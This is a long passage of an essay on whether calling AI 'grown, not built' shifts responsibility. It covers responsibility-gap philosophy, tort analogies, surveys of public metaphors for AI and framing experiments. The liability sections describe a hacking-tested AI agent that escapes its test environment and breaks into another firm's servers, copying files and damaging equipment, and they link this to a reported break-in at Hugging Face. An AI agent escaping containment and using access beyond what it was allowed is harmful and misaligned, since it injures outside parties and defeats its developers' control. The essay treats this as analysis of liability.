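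The phrase about organisms sums up a series of steps in which the maker loses control. A conventional programmer writes every statement. Someone who writes an expert system gives up control over the order in which the program applies its rules, and someone who trains a neural network also gives up having rules that anyone can read. In genetic programming, where simulated evolution writes the code, the maker no longer even chooses the building blocks. An autonomous agent acts where its maker can't see it. Every step of the argument still holds if G0034 replaces "software organisms", because it is about control, and a machine made of cogs could escape its maker's control in the same way.

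Some of Matthias's argument fits current models badly. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so the developer, unlike the maker of the learning lift, can test the exact program that customers will use. Researchers can also read some of what a network has learned. But Matthias's worry about machines that act out of sight, and too fast for anyone to supervise, applies better to the agents of 2026 than to most machines of 2004.

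### Replies to Matthias

A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but people still blame him for drinking and then driving. Philosophers call this tracing, and it applies to anyone who chooses to sell or run a machine they know they can't fully control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But he calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative.

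That defence works for another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist, because the alternative there is often no diagnosis. But it doesn't work for a company that chooses to test an agent's hacking skills, since the company could wait until it had built a better enclosure.

Matthias also argues that statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But American judges have treated probability as relevant to responsibility at least since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand wrote, in a case about a barge that broke loose, that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

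Suppose one test run in a hundred ends with an agent breaking out, a break-out costs outsiders $5 million, and better isolation would prevent it for $20,000 a run. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000 a run. A company that skips the isolation is careless by Hand's formula, even though nobody could have predicted which run would go wrong.

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued for a responsibility gap. He held that responsibility for what an autonomous agent does must lie with its developers, its user or the machine, and he gave reasons to rule out each, arguing in the developers' case that they can't control something autonomous. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) replies that developers design and supervise their agents, and that each party's share of responsibility depends on its abilities and role. This seems right to me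 as a description of ordinary practice, in which a hospital can be responsible for a surgeon's work without guiding the knife.

One proposal for filling the gap is to hold the machine itself responsible. *From coder to creator*, which also describes programmers as creators of software organisms, sets out five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility and suggests that "quasi-responsibility" might be enough. But a machine has no money to pay damages, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, points out that when jurors assign fault to an AI system, either the company or the user has to pay more, or the victim receives less.

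Other philosophers think Matthias treated several problems as one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, nobody who can explain to the victim what happened, no official who can explain it to the public, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent the harm. Matthias's argument concerns blame, and a society could close the other three gaps without closing that one. For example, it could require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to name a person who can stop the agents.

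Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that designers must take responsibility for their systems even when they aren't to blame for the harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on.

### Whether "grown" excuses developers

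Some writers conclude from the growth metaphor that responsibility is lost. Bhattacharya (2025), in *We don't craft AI, we grow it*, an opinion piece by the head of an agency's AI lab, starts from the gardener and the plant and concludes, "Responsibility becomes diffuse." He asks whether the researchers, the engineers or the users should answer for a harm, and says that traditional frameworks of accountability break down. But the fact that nobody wrote the weights doesn't make it harder to find out who chose the data or approved the release. Bhattacharya also asks for humility, restraint and perhaps slower deployment, so he doesn't treat the metaphor as a reason to excuse developers.

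Critics say that this kind of language hides people's decisions. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), people choose the training data, the objectives, the thresholds and the setting in which they use a system. Saying that a system "decided" makes responsibility look less clear than saying that a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model with known limitations. Brookings recommends that laws name the people involved. An agency could write that a particular contractor uses a face-matching program, which a particular developer trained on specified data, instead of writing that AI verifies identity.

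Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, objects even to the words "trained" and "learning". He describes neural networks as simple programs with a very complex configuration file and prefers to say that people configure them. Systems that their makers call autonomous still depend on people for programming, tuning, repairs and fuel, so he concludes that nobody should attribute responsibility to the systems.

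"Configured" is also misleading, because someone who edits a configuration file usually knows what each setting does. Brookings makes a similar mistake when it says that humans and institutions, not AI systems, design the weights, since nobody designs them. A developer could correct that error and seem to have answered the whole charge, so critics would do better to concede the point and focus on the choices people did make.

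Inie, Zukerman and Bender examined scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts, and sorted humanlike descriptions of AI into eight categories, one of which is biological metaphor. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”*, summarises their paper, including the risk that nobody will know whose fault it is when someone follows bad advice from an AI. One suggested revision replaces "the model consumes data" with "data is used in setting model weights", which removes the biological metaphor but leaves out who used the data. "The company used the data to set the model's weights" would include that. Another suggested revision does identify who acted, by changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT".

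Bender and Inie (2026) say in their essay *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that treating a system as an agent obscures what the people who build and use it have done. Fortune (2026) applies the point to the phrase "going rogue", which it calls convenient for the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that in extreme cases companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

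Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot, which had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. When he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. The case shows that the critics' fear is plausible, but that the excuse can fail. The airline relied on the chatbot's supposed agency and did not mention how the chatbot was made.

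That difference matters because most of the words these critics attack, such as "decided" and "rogue", attribute to a machine what should be attributed to a person. "Grown" doesn't have to, since a grower is a person. "The company grew the agent and ran it in a weak enclosure" makes it clear who should answer for the agent. Writers excuse the company when they leave it out and say the agent's behaviour just "emerged". Other verbs allow the same omission, as in "the model was engineered to be helpful", which leaves out whoever chose the rewards.

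### Owing more care for what one doesn't understand

The cultivation metaphor is also compatible with giving developers more responsibility. Leo XIV's encyclical calls AI more cultivated than built, and its paragraph 111 places a special responsibility on developers for what is being "cultivated".

Ignorance excuses people who had no reason to suspect a danger. But a cook who can't identify a mushroom knows that he can't, so he has more reason than an expert to keep it off the menu. Developers who say publicly that they grow models they don't understand are in the same position. If one of them later claimed that nobody could have expected a model to behave surprisingly, the victim's lawyer could quote the developer's own statement in court.

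Taken too far, this principle would forbid useful things. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and patients were much better off. But doctors could watch each patient and adjust the dose, and medicines regulators now require trials even when nobody knows how a drug works. Developers therefore owe more testing, tighter limits and closer monitoring. Requiring them to wait for a full explanation would demand much more, and the metaphor doesn't justify it.

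### One break-in, five roles

Suppose a company tests how well an AI agent can hack. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds leaked passwords, and uses them to enter another firm's servers, where it copies private files and damages some equipment. Nobody told it to attack that firm. Except for the damaged equipment, this resembles the Hugging Face break-in.

The metaphors for making AI suggest different roles for the company, and common law, which judges develop case by case, already has a rule for each. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the US rules in its *Restatements of Torts*. These don't bind courts, but judges often follow them. Strict liability means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

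| Role | Ordinary common-law rule | Source | Result for the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Strict liability for harm from defects in products sold or distributed, but a claim about the design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed | Third Restatement, Products Liability, sections 1 and 2 | The company hadn't sold or distributed the agent, so the victim would probably have to prove carelessness |
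| Keeper of a wild animal | Strict liability for harm typical of such animals, however careful the keeper | Second Restatement, section 507 | The company pays for the equipment even if its enclosure was excellent |
| Keeper of a domestic animal | Strict liability if the keeper knew or had reason to know that the animal was abnormally dangerous; otherwise liability for carelessness | Third Restatement, Physical and Emotional Harm, section 23; Second Restatement, section 518 | It depends largely on what earlier tests had shown |
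| Parent | No liability just for being the parent, but a duty of reasonable care to control a child when the parent has reason to know that this is possible and necessary | Second Restatement, section 316 | The company pays only if it supervised the agent carelessly |
| Farmer | Strict liability for physical harm by livestock that stray onto someone else's land; for crops, mostly carelessness or nuisance | Third Restatement, Physical and Emotional Harm, section 21, for livestock | The company pays for the equipment if the agent is like a cow; if it is like a crop, the answer is less certain |

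The wild-animal rule shows most clearly that responsibility need not shrink when the source of harm is alive and unpredictable. In 1957 an English court made a circus pay after a small dog frightened an elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was ordinarily no more dangerous than a cow and held the circus liable because elephants as a class are dangerous, even though the circus could not predict what this one would do that day.

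An animal's keeper is strictly liable only for the dangers typical of that animal, and would not be strictly liable to someone who tripped over a sleeping bear. Breaking into a computer is about as typical of an agent that a company is testing on hacking as biting is of a bear. But the animal rules mainly protect people, land and belongings. Much of the harm from a break-in is exposed secrets and the cost of cleaning up, so a court would have to extend the rules to cover all of it.

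A domestic animal's keeper is held responsible mainly on the basis of the animal's history. According to a Reuters report that Sinha links to, OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. If the agents were a dog, a lawyer would want to know who had heard about the first incident and when.

English courts have distinguished between plants that somebody planted and plants that grew naturally, and this distinction fits the dispute over "grown" well. In *Crowhurst v Amersham Burial Board* (1878), a cemetery had planted a yew that grew over its fence. A neighbour's horse ate the leaves and died, and the cemetery had to pay. In *Giles v Walker* (1890), thistle seed blew from one farm to another, and the farmer didn't have to pay because the thistles had come up naturally. Courts have since become stricter about natural hazards, but the yew is the better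 comparison for a model because somebody planted it.

The parent has the lightest burden in the table, even though children are alive, unpredictable and hard to control. Society wants people to have children, and children grow up to be responsible for their own actions. Few people keep tigers, and those who do put their neighbours at risk mostly for their own benefit. A developer who wanted sympathy in court might therefore do better to say "we raised it" than "we grew it". Judges would still have good reason to disregard the choice of verb and consider how dangerous the agent was and who benefited from running it.

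### Blame, liability and prevention

Matthias says early in his paper that he won't usually need to distinguish moral from legal responsibility, but the elephant example shows why he needs to. A circus that took every precaution deserves no moral blame, yet it still has to pay for the harm its elephant causes. So even if his argument about control is right about moral blame, developers could still be legally liable.

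A metaphor can probably shift moral blame most easily, because blame depends on what a person knew and could have done, and members of the public rarely have those facts about an AI company. Someone who has heard only that the model "grew that way" may imagine that nobody could have prevented the harm, while someone who has heard that the company "built" it may imagine a careless engineer. Experiments can measure whether people respond this way.

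Metaphors have less effect on legal liability where the rule is settled. An elephant's owner is liable for the harm it does, however he describes the animal. In new kinds of cases, judges reason by analogy, and the analogy they choose can decide who is liable. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired contractors and had not been careless himself. Mr Justice Blackburn still held him liable in 1866, partly by comparing the escaped water to cattle that stray and eat a neighbour's corn. The House of Lords upheld the result two years later. English courts have since narrowed the rule, but in that case a comparison with animals helped make the owner of an engineered structure liable.

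The duty to prevent harm depends on how great the danger is and what someone could do about it, and describing AI as grown rather than built changes neither. A metaphor can still affect whether people notice the duty. An engineer who thinks a model's bad habit simply grew may not look for the reward that encouraged it, though a good gardener would check for weeds and pull them up. Since the Hugging Face break-in, developers who test hacking agents have had reason to expect an escape, so they owe stronger containment to the people it could harm, whether they say they grew the agent or built it.

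## Surveys and text studies of the metaphors people use

In *From tools to thieves*, the largest collection of Americans' own metaphors for AI, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 people to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. About one person in fifty compared AI to something like a plant or an ecosystem. If hardly anyone outside the field thinks of AI as "grown", it matters less whether that metaphor excuses developers.

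The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and told respondents that they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy. They discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left about 11,790.

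To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. Software grouped answers with similar lists into 50 clusters, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20. The merging took judgment. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients in a group they named "synthesizer". They were able to place 10,629 answers in the final groups.

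Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but their own breakdown by age and education makes that hard to accept. People aged 65 and over made up only 1 or 2% of most monthly samples, although more than a fifth of American adults are that old. About two-thirds of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the national share.

Respondents most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Most responses describe what AI does for the user, but some categories of response concern how it is made or where its answers come from.

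| Group | Typical answer | Number | Share | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Google pretending to be a person | 1,029 | 9% | Fell |
| Library | An encyclopedia of everything | 610 | 5% | Fell |
| Child | A child who absorbs what is around it | 419 | 4% | Rose |
| Mirror | A distorted mirror, an echo chamber | 419 | 4% | Fell |
| Synthesizer | Squares sewn into a quilt | 411 | 3% | Fell |
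| Lifeform | A plant, a tree | 229 | 2% | No clear change |
| Animal | A dog learning tricks | 210 | 2% | No clear change |
| Thief | A grave robber | 57 | 0.5% | No clear change |

Adding up the shares of similar metaphors allows a rough comparison. Search engines and libraries, which hold answers for people to find, account for about 14% of the metaphors. Children, lifeforms and animals together make up about 7%, and mirrors, synthesizers and thieves, which rework or take other people's material, make up nearly 8%. Before most people had heard any developer describe AI as "grown", the idea that AI reuses existing work was already about as common as the idea that somebody raises or trains it.

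### What people meant by growing

The closest match to the developers' phrase in Cheng and colleagues' published examples is a bonsai tree. People train the tree, keep it in a small pot and prune it, and the respondent thought AI likewise "needs a human to program, develop and eventually utilize it". The gardener controls how the bonsai grows, whereas Olah used his scaffold image to stress that nobody designs the circuits. The respondent also described AI as something people program, which is the idea that developers use "grown" to correct.

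The paper prints six other answers from the lifeform group. One describes a plant that makes flowers or fruit out of whatever its surroundings supply, good or bad, which is a decent description of how training data works. Another calls AI a tree of knowledge because its intelligence keeps expanding. A third compares it to an apple, which people expect to be shiny but may have bug holes. One is about a river, although the paper groups it with the lifeforms. None of the seven answers includes the idea that AI's makers don't understand how it works inside.

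The respondents who mention growing mostly mean that AI keeps learning more or adapts to its surroundings, whereas developers mean that no one wrote the mechanism. When a company tells the public that its model was grown, listeners may therefore agree but misunderstand what the company means.

The 2% figure also has limits. The researchers asked how AI works, not how people make it, so someone who understood training could still have answered "a calculator". They also stopped collecting answers in August 2024, before Amodei's essays, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Pope's encyclical brought the phrase to larger audiences. The figure is best used as a baseline that a repeat survey could be compared with to see whether the phrase has caught on.

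Over the period the survey covers, the share of humanlike metaphors for AI rose by 34%. The researchers used a language model to test whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "Teacher" counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". Warmth, which the researchers scored by how close an answer was to lists of warm and cold words, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

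These scores are crude for any single answer. For example, the paper lists "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" among metaphors with positive warmth. Monthly averages over a thousand answers are more trustworthy, and they are consistent with the changes in the groups, where people became more likely to say "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" and less likely to say "computer".

### Answers that exist before the question

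A metaphor such as "assistant" leaves open what the assistant does after hearing a question. The Searchlight Institute, a US policy organisation, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked about that directly in August 2025, in a survey of 2,301 American adults. They published the data, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, carried out his own analysis. When asked what AI does in response to a question, respondents chose as follows:

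- 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, which is the accurate answer.
- 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said a person in the background writes each answer.

Random guessing would have given each of the four answers 25%. The accurate answer did barely better than that, and the survey's margin of error is 3.2 points. The database answer did much better, so it seems to appeal to people, even if some of them had never thought about the matter. Using chatbots didn't seem to help, as 27% of regular users chose the accurate answer and 44% chose the database answer.

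Some respondents may have had a better reason for choosing the database than Mishra allows. By August 2025 several popular chatbots could search the web before answering, so users who saw a list of links had seen the chatbot look something up. But even then the model composes its reply word by word, so it isn't looking up "the exact answer".

A second question asked how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% said the systems had read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers had written down rules, and 23% said people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Those who chose rules were describing something like the expert systems of the 1970s, and the third group was partly right about post-training. Mishra found that older people were more likely to choose the rules, which is another reason that the small number of older people in Cheng's sample is a limitation.

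The pollsters' correct answer also uses a metaphor, since a model doesn't "read" the way a person does, though a short multiple-choice question probably left them few alternatives. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India, reports that people lack words for how chatbots process information and fall back on "thinking" and "reading". Most people already know the learning metaphor, so anyone who wants to replace it with "grown" or "configured" has to persuade them to give up familiar verbs.

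The phrase "grown, not built" is aimed at people who think engineers designed the machine's workings. It does correct the third of respondents who think programmers wrote the rules. But 66% chose either the database or the script, and in both accounts the answer existed before anyone asked the question. "Grown" doesn't obviously correct the idea that answers are stored, because databases also grow as people add records to them. The respondent who used the tree of knowledge metaphor could have believed both that the system grew and that it stored answers.

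The storage picture would also mislead people about policy. Someone who believes it could reasonably expect a company to fix a false answer by correcting one record, or to remove dangerous knowledge by deleting a file, although attempts at unlearning often seem only to hide the knowledge. Someone who believes the answers are scripted would conclude that an employee wrote the offending sentence. A plain statement that no stored answer exists would help more of these people than comparing developers to gardeners.

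People do distinguish chatbots from search engines, at least by name. In February 2026, pollsters asked American adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten said chatbots and 3% said search engines, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026). Respondents to the Searchlight poll may regard a chatbot as a new kind of thing and still explain it as if it worked like a search engine.

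### Newspapers, official documents and journals

Researchers have also collected metaphors from published texts. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview by the linguist Brigitte Nerlich on Making Science Public, covers studies that appeared mainly in 2025. The studies of news coverage found that AI was repeatedly compared to human beings, animals and natural forces, and its development to a war, a race or a dance. The overview doesn't include how often each type occurs, so it doesn't show whether "grown" is common in newspapers. Unlike the plant metaphor, the race and war metaphors include the companies and countries that make AI.

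Official documents seem to use less vivid metaphors. Studies of the European Union's AI Act found mostly metaphors of journeys, wars and tools. A study of guidance on AI in education from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, sorted the metaphors into biology, reasoning and leadership, but its examples of biology are "ingest data" and "hallucinates". Inie, Zukerman and Bender's category of biological metaphor likewise covers descriptions of systems as having bodies or neural structures. A count of "biological" language in any of these texts would be weak evidence about the growth metaphor, because a writer can mention neurons without suggesting that anything grew.

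Of the taxonomies of metaphors that Making Science Public sets out, only Michelangelo Conoscenti's has a category for how AI develops and comes into being. The category includes growth and gardens as well as construction and architecture. Conoscenti derived his list from conversations with language models, so it shows which metaphors models produce on request. Because the models learned from human writing, those metaphors must be in use somewhere, but not necessarily by many people.

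Nerlich thinks metaphors for AI changed quickly. In Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, she compares two lists she compiled with Claude's help, one from August 2024 and one from 2025. The 2024 list is full of oracles, wizards, assistants and Swiss Army knives, while the 2025 list has funhouse mirrors, fast food and "colonising loudspeakers". She describes the overall change as a move from wonder to reckoning and identifies seven shifts within it, including from benefits to specific harms, from personal use to effects on society, and from magic to ordinary materials.

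Nerlich drew the first list from public discussion and the second from academic papers, many of them by scholars critical of AI. She acknowledges that the people making the metaphors changed along with the metaphors, and that the boundaries between the lists are fuzzy. The comparison therefore can't show that any one group changed its mind. Cheng's team, who asked the public the same question every month, found a move towards warmer metaphors in the period just before. The public may have turned critical after August 2024, or the second list may be more critical because critics write more papers.

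Nerlich reports that comparisons with an encyclopedia or an infinite library have largely disappeared from academic discussion. But in the same year, the most common explanation of chatbots among American adults was that they look things up.

### Maas's catalogue

The longest list of AI analogies made specifically for policymakers is LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. He collected 55 from expert, official and public debate, without claiming to be exhaustive, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. He sorted them by what AI is, how it operates, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. None of these categories covers how AI is made, so the analogies about that are scattered among the first three.

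| Entry | Maas's heading | What it emphasises, according to Maas |
|---|---|---|
| Organism, or artificial life | What AI is | Ecological "messiness"; studying the causes of machine behaviour as biologists study animals |
| Evolutionary process | How AI operates | New, unpredictable or creative results; "perverse" solutions that earn the reward without doing the task |
| Optimization process | How AI operates | The failure of intuitions drawn from human behaviour; the risk of pursuing the wrong target |
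| Technology base, or foundation model | How AI operates | Reuse for many purposes, some unforeseen; errors that spread to systems built on top; developers' liability |
| Our creation, or "mind children" | How people relate to AI | Duties like those of parents; humanity as a good or bad example |
| IT product, for comparison | What AI is | Business as usual; procurement and product safety rules |

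The organism entry is milder than critics of biological language might expect. Its main suggestion is a way of doing research, close to what Ameisen's team does when it studies a model as if it were a mouse, and it doesn't imply that nobody is responsible or that the AI will escape. Of the six entries, only the foundation, a metaphor from building, mentions developers' liability. The parental entry also gives humanity duties, but they are duties to the AI rather than to the people it harms.

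Some of the entries are closer to literal descriptions than to analogies. Training a neural network is literally an optimization process, as the one-weight program showed, and the risk that it pursues the wrong target follows from the arithmetic. The warning about foundations also holds without the metaphor, because a flaw in one set of weights will often carry over to every product that uses them. Only the entries on the organism and the mind children rely heavily on the comparison itself.

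The right-hand column is Maas's reading of the analogies, and he didn't test whether hearing "organism" made officials more interested in studying behaviour. Another lawyer could attach quite different policies to the same word, such as quarantine, laboratory licensing, or the kind of strict liability that applies to keepers of wild animals. LawAI presents the column as examples, and Maas says he isn't recommending any one metaphor. A drafter can use it as a checklist of matters to consider, but not to predict how a committee will respond to a word.

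### Which comes first, the metaphor or the attitude

Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes with three questions about trust, such as whether AI's output would be accurate, and five about willingness to use it, such as whether people would share their feelings with it. Age, gender, race, survey date and frequency of use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and humanlikeness raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%.

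People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. The metaphor may influence trust, but an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator may already distrust AI before she calls it a thief. Something else, such as a friend's bad experience, could also produce both the metaphor and the distrust. Everyone supplied a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "thief" might have led some people to rate AI lower than they otherwise would have.

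The paper states that its data don't permit conclusions about cause. It still advises developers and designers to choose their figurative language carefully and suggests that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". That advice is reasonable on grounds of accuracy, but the survey doesn't show that following it would change anyone's trust. Making Science Public goes further and treats the results as evidence of how trust and adoption "can be metaphorically manipulated". To show that, researchers would have to assign the metaphors at random.

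Maas's historical examples have a similar weakness. He says that the US military's use of the word "cyberspace" for the internet, which made it a domain of conflict like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It may have, but officers who wanted a new command also had good reason to prefer a word that made the internet sound like territory.

Cheng's team asked eight questions about trust and use, but none about regulation or who should pay for harm. A person can trust a chatbot with her feelings and still want the government to inspect it. In a Searchlight Institute survey, most respondents supported regulating AI, while only 28% chose the accurate account of how a chatbot answers. They evidently didn't need the growth metaphor to want rules, though a different idea of how chatbots work might have led them to want different ones.

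## Experiments on whether wording changes judgments

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether a metaphor changes attitudes if researchers randomly assign the descriptions people read. Readers' earlier opinions then do not affect which wording they get, so a difference in attitudes between large groups very probably comes from the text.

The best-known experiments on whether wording changes judgments are about crime, not AI, but writers on AI metaphors often cite them. Later researchers have disputed them in detail.

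### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether people carry their ideas about beasts and viruses over to crime. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal wild beast preying on a city or a literal virus infecting one. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading.

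In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, more jobs). Among students who gave a usable answer, 74% of the beast group and 56% of the virus group favoured enforcement.

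Four online experiments followed.

| Experiment | What readers saw | People analysed | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several beast or virus phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word, in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | The word alone, in a synonym task before a report without it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | As in 2, but readers chose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
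| 5 | As in 4, with the word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment suggests that thinking about beasts isn't enough, and that people have to hear crime described as a beast. The fifth suggests that the description has to come early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky explain this by saying that a metaphor affects how people understand the sentences after it. For example, readers told that a city's "defense systems have weakened" may think it needs guards if crime was called a beast, or medicine if it was called a virus. If they are right, an article that opens by saying AI is grown should influence readers more than one that says so at the end.

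Only 3% to 15% of readers, depending on the experiment, named the metaphor as an important influence on their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures instead. The paper became famous partly because the metaphors shifted answers by roughly 18 percentage points, while Republicans and everyone else differed by only 8. The 8-point gap reflects disagreement about one invented city in a few small online samples, so the comparison doesn't show that metaphors generally influence people more than party loyalty does.

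LawAI cites the 2011 study but cautions that most people who read "virus" still favored enforcement. This is true of the first two experiments as originally coded. But many people had written only that Addison needed more police, and police can prevent crime as well as punish it. In the second experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked what the police were for and used the replies to reclassify these answers. Support for enforcement then fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group, so the majorities in the two groups favored different approaches.

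People who write their own answer may put down the first thing they think of, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave readers a list of policies to choose from. They again reported an effect of metaphor.

### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that a single word could have this effect. They pointed out that nobody in the original studies had read a literal opening sentence for comparison, and that the version meant to test one metaphorical word also contained other metaphors, such as a city that was once "in good shape" and had "succumbed" to crime. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem", and wrote versions without the other metaphors.

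They ran the experiment four times, once in Dutch and three times in English, and asked people to rank five policies. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four. In each of the first three experiments they analysed responses from about 250 people, which by their own calculation gave less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. They therefore recruited more people for the fourth and analysed responses from 1,026. An enforcement policy was the first choice of 53% of those who read "beast", 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem". The small gap between beast and virus is the opposite of the predicted effect and is well within what chance would produce.

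In the first two experiments, participants also ranked the policies before reading the text. Steen and colleagues scored each ranking from 0, if the top two policies were both reform, to 2, if both were enforcement. After reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans, whichever word they had read. Steen's team suggests that reading about a crime wave makes people want enforcement. That is plausible, but the first question was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about one city where crime was soaring, which could also justify a different answer.

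Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, argued in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the disagreement came largely from one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people rated them at 59 in 2011, but a new group of 242 people rated them at 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in the Amsterdam team's largest experiment too.

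The new ratings are good evidence that the old coding was out of date. Still, a finding is fragile if it depends on how researchers classify one ambiguous policy, especially when they reclassify it after seeing the data. Thibodeau and Boroditsky addressed this by running another experiment without that policy. They analysed 521 people who chose between more street patrols and better schooling, and again reported the effect.

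They also objected to "problem" as a neutral comparison. "Beast" sounds worse than "problem" and is a more vivid and less usual word for crime, so a difference in responses to them could have several causes. Any test of "grown" against a literal description will have the same difficulty. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between "beast" and "virus", which was the main point in dispute.

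Studies that pool many experiments suggest that the usual effect is small. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using metaphor instead of literal language and persuading people. If two groups are the same size and opinion is split about evenly, that correlation corresponds to a gap of about seven percentage points between them. *Metaphorical Framing in Political Discourse Through Words vs. Concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) reported stronger effects in experiments that changed the broader reasoning of a message than in those that changed individual words.

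A seven-point gap is much smaller than the 17 points in the second crime experiment. With about 125 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 17 points or more. It will usually miss smaller effects, and those it does detect will tend to look larger than they are. The original result may therefore reflect a real effect but greatly overstate its size. Seven points would matter in a close vote, but would rarely turn an opponent of regulation into a supporter.

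### Words for AI

Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 in 2018, and people argued about who deserved the credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine and colleagues had people read about a similar case. Some texts described the AI as an agent that created the work, and others described it as a tool the artist used. The agent wording led readers to see the AI as more humanlike, and to hold the artist less responsible and the technologist who had developed the system more responsible.

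This last result complicates the criticism that humanlike language helps companies avoid blame. When the system was called an agent, participants assigned less responsibility to the person using it and more to the person who made it. An experiment that measured only whether "humans" were responsible would have combined the two and might have found no effect. The result for art may not apply to accidents, where people are assigning blame and the maker is a large company, but it is a good reason to ask about users and makers separately.

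In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer, Tim Hunsicker and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which people judged automated decision systems under names such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

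These names aren't exact synonyms, so someone who hears "artificial intelligence" may reasonably picture a different machine from someone who hears "computer program", and may trust it differently. The experiment shows that the choice of name matters, which is useful to anyone writing a questionnaire or a law, but it doesn't show that people who know the same facts about a machine judge it differently depending on its name.

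Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues (2020) came closer to holding the facts constant, because their participants used the system themselves. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, 260 people chatted with what they thought was an AI assistant. Some had seen it described with a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as "toddler", and others with one that suggested high competence. Human operators secretly typed the replies, without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen.

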